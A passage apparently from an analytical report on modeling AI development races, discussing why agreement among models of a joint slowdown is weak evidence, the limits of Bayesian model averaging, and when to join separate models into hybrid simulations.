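| *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, risk above the upper cutoff | Firms can sustain a safe pace | It earns more than by racing |

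A joint slowdown improves outcomes in all four models, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each modeler assumed that racing harms the other side, which made the result likely from the start. In Han and colleagues' model, the result reverses when the risk is below 33%. The models therefore support only the conditional claim that a joint slowdown is worthwhile if racing is dangerous enough, and none of them measures that danger. Their results differ when one side slows down alone, largely because their assumptions differ about whether one remaining racer is as dangerous as two.

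When side-by-side comparison fails, the usual reason is that the models share assumptions. Suppose four models each have a 30% chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.8%. But if all four depend on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and all would be wrong if it were false, the chance that all four are wrong is at least 20%. An analyst should list what the models have in common before counting how many agree.

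Averaging the models doesn't solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues recommend considering Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well and has improved weather forecasts. But weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, while nobody has a record of past takeoffs, so the weights would be opinions. The average would also hide the disagreement that made the comparison useful. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that policymakers can handle uncertainty about AI catastrophe with tools other than guessed probabilities. It is probably better here to report each model's result next to the assumption that produced it.

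### When joining is worth the cost

Joining models adds inputs quickly. The growth equation for one developer needs three inputs: a starting level, k and g. The two-developer hybrid needs eight, since it adds a second starting level, two safety shares, the time between reviews and the age of the information. The number of pairs of inputs that might depend on each other rises from 3 to 28. Trying three values for every input takes 27 runs for the growth equation and 6,561 for the hybrid. A computer can do that in seconds, but no one has measured how an AI company's safety spending responds to losing a lead, so the values tried in the extra runs would mostly be guesses.

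Small models also make mistakes easier to find. Anyone can check Sytsma's borrowed number because the calculation fits on one line. In a large simulation, the same confusion between a constant and a coefficient could go unnoticed in a link between two sub-models that each work correctly alone. Brailsford and colleagues warn that hybrid simulation can make simple problems complicated, and suspect some researchers chose the method first and then looked for a problem.

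Comparing separate models can't always replace joining them, though. In the two-developer example, X leads permanently in a model of growth with constant safety spending, while Y leads from the first year on in a model with a single choice at the start. An analyst comparing the two results would see that they disagree, but would have no reason to suspect that the lead might keep switching between X and Y.

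A sensible approach is to start with small separate models and join two of them only if each affects the other during the period in question. The modeler can test the link by cutting it and running the model again. In the two-developer example, fixing both safety shares at 25% cuts the link and reduces the number of lead changes from five to zero. The modeler therefore needs the link to predict who will be ahead, but can leave it out if the only question is when the first developer will reach a level of 10, because that happens in the second half of the third year either way.
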